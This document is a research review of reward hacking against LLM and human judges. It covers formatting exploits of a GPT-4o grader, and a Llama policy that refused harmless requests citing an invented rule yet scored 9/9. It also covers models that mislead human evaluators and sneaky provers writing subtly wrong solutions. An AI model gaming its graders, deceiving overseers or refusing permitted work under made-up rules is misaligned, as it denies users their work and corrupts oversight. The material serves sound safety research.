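*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that adds little computation to training. At each step, the method removes a random part of every rubric and calculates the reward from the remaining criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

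On average, dropout doesn't change what the reward favours. If it removes each criterion with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which GRPO's scaling cancels. What changes is the noise. The variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on it. Suppose one answer leads by 5 points because of a single criterion with weight 5, and another leads by 5 points spread over five criteria with weight 1. With f = 0.5, the variance is 6.25 for the first answer and 1.25 for the second. The policy therefore gets a much less reliable signal for exploits that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It would explain slower exploitation better than none at all, since noise averages out over enough steps.

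The results fit that reading. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score, on test questions with separate rubrics. These are the averages over steps 400–600, in percent:

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, half dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
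| Training judge's score minus gold score | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Best gold score at any step | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the gold score at step 600 was 21.5 points below its peak when training without dropout and 16.4 points below when training with it. Stopping near step 200 would have preserved more quality than dropout did, but a developer would need the gold score to know when to stop. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

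Dropout works less well when several criteria measure the same thing, because those that remain still reward the same trick. If two near-duplicate criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, dropout removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects.

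Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be noise. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, two runs with ordinary dropout had gold scores of 23.1 and 26.2, a 3.1-point difference that is larger than the whole benefit of dropout for the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine. The largest gain from removing similar criteria together, 2.8 points, comes from a comparison with the weaker of these two runs. Averaged over both runs of each method, the gain is about 0.9. The 7-point improvement in science is more convincing.

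Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, and it doesn't change the balance between including facts and avoiding errors. Because the gold judge used rubrics too, the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the complementary approach of repairing the rubric before training starts.

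## A short-answer grader that rewarded formatting

Jinyan Su, a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, came across a grader that failed at what should be the easiest kind of grading, where each question has one short correct answer and the grader can see it. Su described the case in a blog post, *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). Su raised scores from the same grader both by training a policy and by only rewriting a policy's answers, which allows a rare comparison of the two methods.

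### One run out of sixteen

Su trained models to solve mathematics problems, answer factual questions and decline unanswerable ones. Each of four open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) was trained on each of four mixes of these tasks, for 16 GRPO runs. The factual questions came from HotpotQA. GPT-4o compared the policy's answer to each one with the reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer marked correct earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0.

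The grader's instructions came from SimpleQA, a test with questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) read 300 grades produced with these instructions and disagreed with only two. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o graded about 97–99% of ordinary answers correctly when it had the correct reference answer.

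In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA. The 95% on SimpleQA is hardly credible for a model this small. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 commercial models on the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that Su used, and the best answered 55.3% correctly without web search.

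### What the accepted answers contained

Su then took a fixed sample of 150 questions from each test and checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. These are the SimpleQA results, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Policy | Accepted by the grader | Contained the reference | Accepted without containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.3% (8) | 8.0% (12) | 1 |
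| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% (47) | 6.7% (10) | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed tasks | 4.7% (7) | 10.0% (15) | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% (6) | 4.0% (6) | 2 |

The grader accepted only one of the untrained model's 138 answers that lacked the reference, but 40 of the trained policy's 140. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from under 1% to 29%, although the grader itself had not changed. On HotpotQA, it accepted 50.7% of the trained policy's answers, while 16.0% contained the reference. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the table shows that it is a share of all answers. About 15% of the accepted ones contained the reference.)

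String matching is a crude gold score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that exact matching misses many correct answers, and some SimpleQA Verified references are numerical ranges, so a correct number may not match. But string matching disagreed with only one of the eight accepted answers from the untrained model, so it is very unlikely to have missed 40 correct answers from the same model after training on different questions. The trained model's answers were also longer, which gave them more chances to contain the reference by accident.

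Chance variation in the grading doesn't explain the result either. Su graded the trained policy's answers five more times, and the SimpleQA score stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%. Between 95% and 97% of individual answers got the same grade every time. Haas and colleagues had looked for weaknesses in the same grading prompt by grading each answer ten times and reading the answers whose grades varied most. They found that extra information and hedging often confused the grader. Their method would probably have missed this flaw, because the grader's mistakes were so consistent.

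The trained policy learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Su treats all of this as formatting, but invented background is content and might persuade a grader in a way that headings alone would not. Either way, this is judge error rather than an incomplete rubric, because under the grading prompt only meaning matters and an answer must not contradict the reference.

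Having the correct answer did not protect another grader either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the correct answer when scoring solutions to school mathematics problems. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, but accuracy on test problems peaked early.

### Rewriting answers without changing their content

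To find out whether the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullet points and structure to existing answers while leaving the answers themselves alone, then graded them again with the same grader. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the principle behind this kind of test. If T is a change that preserves an answer's facts and logic, an unbiased judge's score s should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

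where x is the question together with the answer. The test needs no gold score, because nobody has to know which answers are correct, only that the change did not make them any more correct.

Su repeated the test with a second rewriter, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)". The table shows the percentage of answers the grader accepted:

| Policy | Questions | Original answers | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
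|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | – |
| Mixed tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Rewriting added 7.3 to 17.3 points to the score of every policy that had not already exploited the grader. Su concludes that GPT-4o is systematically biased toward structured answers when it grades factual questions. This would support the existence claim without any training or search.

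The conclusion depends on the rewriter having left the content unchanged, and Su reports no check of that. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-4o answers 34.4% of questions correctly by itself, and GPT-5 and o3 about 51%. A rewriter that replaced some wrong answers with right ones would also have raised the score, and GPT-5's larger gains are as consistent with such corrections as with a more persuasive layout. Running the string match on the rewritten answers would have helped to distinguish these explanations. *VoirDire* (2026) similarly warns that one set of GPT-4 rewrites, meant to add rich formatting, can also rephrase or expand the answer.

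*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the unintended changes a language model makes when it rewrites a text to alter one feature. In one example, a reward model gave −7.6 to a film review full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The first letter had made no difference, and the whole gain came from typos that GPT-4o had corrected without being asked. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that side effects present in both cancel out.

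Applying this to Su's grader would mean adding structure to an answer, removing it again and comparing the two grades. If GPT-4o corrected the answer while adding structure, both versions would probably be correct. The effects of the correction would cancel only approximately, because Reber and colleagues assume that the effects of different changes add up. A grader that only accepts or rejects may pass a corrected answer with or without headings, which would hide any effect of the headings.

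There is also some evidence against a general formatting bias in GPT-4o. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five judges compare formatted and plain versions of the same content. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, GPT-4o scored 0.10 and the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.76. The tasks differ because Soumik's judges saw both versions side by side, which makes it easier to notice that the content is the same. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that something besides headings and bullet points contributed to the gains.

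### The size of the two effects

If the rewriting gains do come from the grader's bias, they show how far a very weak optimizer can exploit the flaw that training exploited. The untrained model is the starting point for both:

| | SimpleQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from rewriting with GPT-4o | 12.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Gain from rewriting with GPT-5 | 14.7 points | 12.0 points |
| Gain from training | 26.0 points | 26.7 points |

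Training raised the score about two to four times as much as rewriting did, which supports the severity claim. The samples are small, but the difference is probably not due to chance. The trained policy beat even the better rewriter by 11.3 points on SimpleQA and 14.7 on HotpotQA, or roughly 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. These standard errors account only for the choice of questions, and a single exploited run can't show how much the gain from training would vary between runs.

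The ratio may overstate training's advantage over a real prompt search, because the rewriting applied one fixed instruction and did not use the grader's scores. A search would try many layouts and keep the one that scored highest, and it might also find the "Key context" section.

Training had not fully exploited the grader's flaw, either. Su writes that rewriting barely moved the trained policy's score, but GPT-4o's rewrites raised it by 10.0 points on SimpleQA, almost as much as they raised the other scores. On HotpotQA, which the policy had trained on, both rewriters lowered its score, by 4.0 and 5.3 points. Su argues that the policy had already settled on a layout that suited the grader, so any change lowered its score. That is plausible for HotpotQA, though the drops amount to only six and eight questions.

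A larger uncertainty is that the training curves reached about 95% on both tests, while the final tables show 31.3% and 50.7%. Su does not explain the gap, and the repeated gradings rule out random variation in the grader. The policy may have used the exploit less by the end of training, or the two evaluations may have used different settings. If the curves are right, training at its peak gained about 90 points on SimpleQA, more than seven times the gain from rewriting with GPT-4o. Training gained more than rewriting on either set of figures, but how much more is unknown.

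### Runs that did not exploit the grader

The other 15 runs are evidence to the contrary, because none of them showed the same jump. Four of them trained only on mathematics, where the reward came from a checker instead of GPT-4o, so they could not have learned to exploit GPT-4o. In the remaining 11, the grader rewarded answers to factual questions, but the policy did not adopt the layout.

Su reports the rewriting test for only one of these 11 runs, the mixed-task run of Qwen3-4B. Rewriting its answers raised the score by 12.0 to 17.3 points, so a higher score was available that the model did not learn to get in training. The same is probably true of the other ten runs, since they had the same grader, but three different base models produced most of those answers.

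The same-flaw claim therefore held in one of the 12 runs where it could have, or one of four counting only runs trained entirely on HotpotQA. In the mixed runs, HotpotQA supplied 40% or 45% of the training questions, which gave the policy fewer chances to earn a reward from the layout. A developer who had tried rewriting before the experiment would have correctly learned that the grader had a flaw, but could not have reliably predicted whether a particular run would exploit it. Even the run that did exploit it would have shown no sign of exploitation if it had stopped at step 300.

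Lyu and colleagues point out that a policy must produce a pattern before training can reward it, so a policy may not learn an exploit even when one is available. Headings appeared in up to 22% of HotpotQA answers in the other runs, so the missing element may instead have been the full layout or the invented context.

When the starting policy already uses a format often, weak and strong optimizers can both exploit a bias toward it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) biased reward models by adding a few comparisons that favoured bold text or lists. When such comparisons made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for answers with lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They then trained Llama-3-8B by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a policy to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. The model already used bold text and lists heavily before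 this training, and used them even more afterward. Best-of-n sampling also exploited the biases.

### A shorter grading prompt

After the exploited run, Su replaced the long SimpleQA prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with a much shorter one. Under the new prompt, the grader judges only whether the predicted answer is semantically equivalent to the reference. Su also lowered the grader's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.5 to 0. Haas and colleagues had instead made the same prompt 15% longer and told the grader to consider only the part of an answer that directly addresses the question.

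Su has since trained many more combinations of models, data and prompts without seeing any reward hacking. This is weak evidence that the new prompt is better, because hacking was uncommon with the old one. If each run against the old prompt had a 1 in 12 chance of exploiting it, ten more such runs would all stay clean 42% of the time:

$$\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

It would take 35 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, and Su does not say how many there were. The true rate could also be lower than 1 in 12, which would require even more runs. The later runs also differed in other ways, so something besides the prompt could have kept them clean.

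Su now uses the new grader for both training and evaluation. The original exploit was easy to notice because the score jumped suddenly, but a policy that gradually learned to game the new grader could look as if it were improving.

A more direct test would give the new grader the 150 SimpleQA answers from the exploited run. The old grader accepted 47 of them, and only ten contained the reference. If the new grader still accepted about 40, the change of prompt probably would not explain the later clean runs. Repeating the rewriting test with the new grader would show whether added structure still raises scores. Su reports neither test, though each would take only a few hundred short calls to GPT-4o.

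## Training against judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring might be harder to fool than one that gives only a number. In Wahi's tests, a code-quality judge matched slightly more of the reference scores when it gave its reasons first. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used reasoning judges in full training runs. The gold judge's scores kept rising, but the policy they inspected had raised them by learning to deceive that judge as well.

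### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used the results to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as smaller judges.

The direct judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, which is known as distillation. They then went through GRPO. If the gold judge's score was s and the small judge's was ŝ, the small judge's reward was

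$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that was three points off therefore got 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

The finished judges supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO on general user requests for up to 1,200 steps. The policies were built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The gold judge graded them on 1,000 held-out requests.

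Every policy trained against a direct judge ended up overoptimized. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold score fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. With a larger judge, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Two remedies also failed with the direct judge. The first was to give it a rubric for each request, written by the gold judge, both in training and when it graded the policy. The second was a KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues tested only on the Llama policy. Overoptimization occurred at all four penalty weights they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

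Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again came close to the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the gold score rose too.

### A high gold score for useless answers

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests, cited a made-up rule against them and assessed its own refusal favourably. One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, and the policy did not write one. The gold judge treated the made-up rule as real, found nothing adversarial and scored the answer 9 out of 9.

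The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge chooses between each answer and a baseline model's answer instead of scoring answers one at a time. The judge was GPT-4.1, and the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
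| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that scores answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

By this measure, a small model that refused to write scored higher on creative writing than DeepSeek-R1. The second row comes from a separate run in which the judge compared pairs of answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long, and the policy learned a related deception that also worked on hard prompts.

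GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the benchmark does not show that the strategy would fool another company's judge. The policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B also did not reach the same level as the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. A developer who had tested a judge by training one of the Qwen models could have badly underestimated how well the Llama model would learn to fool it.

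### Equal agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It is multiplied by 100 here, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.82 | Overoptimization |
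| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Overoptimization |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.10 | Overoptimization |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 85.99 | Overoptimization |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.34 | Kept rising |

Two judges scored almost the same on the fixed test (85.94 and 85.99), but the gold score rose with one and fell with the other. The direct judge with rubrics, which had the highest agreement, also led to overoptimization.

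The deciding factor was access to the gold judge's reasoning. Size is an unlikely explanation because the larger of the two nearly equal judges did worse. The judges without distillation also reasoned before scoring, but they had learned to do so from the gold scores alone. Liu and colleagues also tried the original Qwen3-4B, without fine-tuning, as a reasoning judge, and policies trained against it improved only a little by the gold score.

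Policies trained against judges that reasoned longer got higher gold scores. The distilled 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict. A version distilled from reasoning of about 43 tokens had an agreement of 79.88 and led to worse overoptimization. A version with about 200 tokens reached an agreement of 85.99 and produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the longest reasoning. With the smallest distilled judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still fell, though less severely than with a direct judge of the same size.

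Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning can be critical. But their results fit equally well with the less welcome possibility that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses. Responses that get undeserved high scores from the trained judge would then be likely to get them from the gold judge too.

A fixed test may be more useful when it uses the policy's own answers. The 738 test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, not from the policies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested judges on answers the policies gave before training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solving school mathematics problems. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning or seeing the correct answer.

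Wang measured how reliably each judge scored correct answers above wrong ones, and compared this with how thoroughly the policy later fooled it. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, more reliable judges tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69), but the 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14.

Judge size helped within a family but was a poor guide across families. These are the false-positive rates with the smaller policy:

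| Judge | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

### An exploit that appeared after 700 steps

In the runs with reasoning judges, the gold score rose fairly slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues think the policies had probably discovered an effective strategy by then. A developer who stopped at step 600 would have seen slow improvement and had little reason to suspect the judge.

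By step 700, the judge had graded at least 700,000 answers. The longest prompt search by Agrawal and colleagues used 7,051, which is less than seven training steps' worth. If a flaw takes hundreds of thousands of graded answers to find, a short search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the judge has no such flaw.

A prompt search might still find such an exploit quickly, because it does not rely on chance. But a refusal on its own probably scores badly, so a search that keeps only improvements might have to propose most of the strategy at once. Liu and colleagues did not run a prompt search, so nobody knows how well one would have done.

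Other flaws appear much sooner. Wang counted a judge as partly fooled once it accepted 30% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. On average, each combination reached this point between steps 13 and 49. At 64 answers per step, that is about 800 to 3,200 graded answers, few enough for a prompt search. The accepted answers were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake, such as a wrong final sum. The policy already wrote answers like these and the judges already accepted many of them, so the flaw had high exposure from the start. The Llama policy's strategy was presumably almost absent at first, which would explain why it took longer to appear.

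### When the gold judge fails with the proxy

The Llama policy would have passed the usual test for judge gaming, because its proxy and gold scores rose together. If each judge's score is true quality plus that judge's bias, the gap between the two scores is

$$J_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{gold}} = B_{\text{proxy}} - B_{\text{gold}}$$

Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score cancels out true quality and any bias the judges share. Suppose quality falls by 3 points while the proxy's bias grows by 7 and the gold judge's by 6. The proxy score rises by 4 and the gold score by 3, so the gap between them grows by only 1 point.

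Yang and colleagues used a stronger model as the gold judge in their dropout experiments, and they acknowledge that its scores are not ground truth. They argue that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve by a constant, so it can neither create nor hide a divergence between the curves. That is correct, but in the Llama run the gold judge's bias grew as the policy learned to exploit it.

This weakens every study that uses a stronger model as its gold standard, though not equally. A falling gold score is still good evidence of damage, because a shared flaw would normally push the score up, though the damage may be larger than it looks. A stable or rising gold score is much weaker evidence that a policy is sound, so findings that a remedy works are weakened most. One such finding is that dropout helps, although Yang and colleagues' gold judge came from a different developer than their training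 judge, which makes a shared flaw less likely.

Using several gold judges reduces the risk. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) averages two gold reward models built on different model families and checks the results with a separate judge. The main findings were in the same direction under each. The gold model built on Qwen favoured answers from Qwen policies by only about 0.05 standard deviations more than the other gold model did.

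But judges from different families can share a flaw too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts on school mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed near 20%. Other judges then graded its wrong answers from before and after the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
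| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy had never trained against the Llama or Gemma judge, but its wrong answers became more likely to pass each of them. Training against the strict panel did not solve the problem either. These results come from a deliberately hard setting in which the policy had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, it got 76–88% of problems right, and the judge's pass rate was only 9 to 13 points higher than the policy's accuracy.

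An answer key cannot share a judge's flaws in this way. Using an answer key, Wang found that none of the 12 combinations gained more than 4 points of average accuracy, even though the judges accepted more answers in all 11 for which Wang recorded acceptance. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy fell as a weaker judge's rewards rose. For open-ended tasks, the closest substitute for an answer key is having people read the outputs, and reading about 100 of them was enough to expose the Llama policy.

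### A later test with the opposite result

No direct replication of the reasoning-judge experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the closest later test suggests the opposite. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than direct judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the policy trained against the direct judge higher. Policies trained against direct judges led by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three.

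Details of how the judges were trained and how the gold judges worked help reconcile the two studies. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on the gold judge's verdicts, with no gold reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues found that judges trained this way led to overoptimization. The gold judge in the story experiment scored without reasoning first, while the other study's gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold judge produced the highest gold scores.

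Raychev and colleagues suggest that some of the direct judges' advantage may come from preferences they share with the gold judge. To check, they had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the matched settings. It chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one of those settings, 94% of the direct judge's best stories had the same opening line, but the gold judge's rating was high despite this repetition.

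Their results also confirm that agreement is a poor way to choose a judge for training. They saved several versions of one reasoning judge during its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

### Warnings in the judge's prompt

In preliminary runs, policies had learned to write text aimed at the judge, so Liu and colleagues instructed the judge in its prompt to check whether an answer was crafted to get a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. They also marked where each answer began and ended so that the judge would not mistake the policy's text for instructions. The Llama policy found its strategy with these defences in place.

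After reading its outputs, the researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt to target the new pattern, changed the prompt's format and structure, and put rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b is trained to prioritize. They made several attempts, but the gold judge still failed to detect the strategy. The researchers give no detection rates, so the warnings may have helped with some answers.

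A developer who finds a flaw by prompt search will be tempted to try the same fix and describe the flaw in the judge's prompt. This failure is a reason to test the fix before training by giving the patched judge the answers that exploited the old one. The test needs only a few hundred calls to the judge, but passing it would show only that the judge now catches those answers. A policy can still find another flaw, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked exploits with a fixed rule, even though that rule did not depend on the judge recognizing them.

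Changing a judge's procedure can reduce how often it accepts wrong answers more than changing its instructions does. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge prompted to solve the problem itself and then compare answers still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%. With this procedure as the training reward, the judge's false-positive rate stayed at zero.

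That fix suits problems with a single correct answer, but it may not work for open-ended tasks. For hard prompts, Arena-Hard already tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it received. The Llama policy trained with the comparison judge still won 86.2% of the time. In one judgment that Liu and colleagues published, GPT-4.1's own answer followed requirements that the policy had invented. GPT-4.1 had already received the policy's text when it wrote that answer, so a stricter version would have the judge write its answer before receiving the policy's.

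## Verifiers trained against stronger provers, and scalable oversight

A judge can work out its own answer first only if it can solve the problem. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise models on work that the supervisor could not judge well unaided, so this remedy is unavailable where people need it most. The supervisor might be an older model, or a person with ten minutes to review a program. In both cases, the policy is more capable than its judge, and training rewards the policy for whatever the judge accepts.

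Oversight by such a judge depends on its false-positive rate on answers from a policy that has trained against it. An accuracy test on ordinary outputs measures that rate only for the policy before training. The rate after training can be far higher, as it was for Wang's judges.

### When the judges are people

People can also be the weaker judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Having people grade every output would have cost too much, so they used rewards that stood in for human approval. For stories, the reward came from a reward model trained on human judgments. For programs, it depended on passing the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Human evaluators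 then checked outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

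The outputs were hardly more correct than before, but the evaluators' false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points on stories and 18 on programs. Each story question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The cause is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models scored answers without the story. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward-model setting with a newer policy, full stories for both models and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return,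 so the missing text is not the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human study.

The 2024 figures are still good evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from those trained models, but poor evidence about ordinary training on human approval, because the story policy had little chance to earn reward by answering correctly. According to the critique, the original researchers defended the missing text as part of a realistic set-up. That defence is weak for reading comprehension, where a developer can supply the story, but scalable oversight does have to deal with supervisors who cannot check the answer.

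### Rounds of a prover-verifier game

One response is to retrain the judge whenever a policy learns to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

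The prover has two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role its prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it should convince the verifier anyway. Each round has three steps:

1. A fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
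2. A fresh copy of the prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles. An answer key decides whether each solution is correct.
3. The new prover's solutions go into the mixture for the next verifier.

Nothing else carries over between rounds. The verifier gets better only because its training data contain more of the solutions that fooled earlier verifiers.

The reward compares each solution with others in the same role. If V′ is a solution's verifier score minus the average for its group, then

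$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose four sneaky solutions have V′ of 2, 1, 0 and −3, and only the second is correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The prover therefore learns to write solutions that are both wrong and convincing, whereas a policy trained on an ordinary judge's score becomes wrong only if that happens to raise its score.

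The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium has exactly these properties in an idealized game where the prover can write anything and the verifier moves first. Soundness holds largely because, if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier's loss would no longer be at its minimum. Real networks cannot play every strategy, so the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches such an equilibrium.

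### Harder verifiers to fool, and clearer solutions

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to attack them, using three rewards and training for up to 8,000 steps. Attacks took longer to succeed in later rounds. No attack succeeded after the initial round against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, but two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 against verifiers a thousandth of its size.

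The successful exploits also became more subtle. One early solution that scored well was supposed to work out how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, but it rambled about the seller's relatives and never worked out the number. A later one was about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. Every step was sensible except one, which gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That error raised the paint needed from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's bill from $75 to $100.

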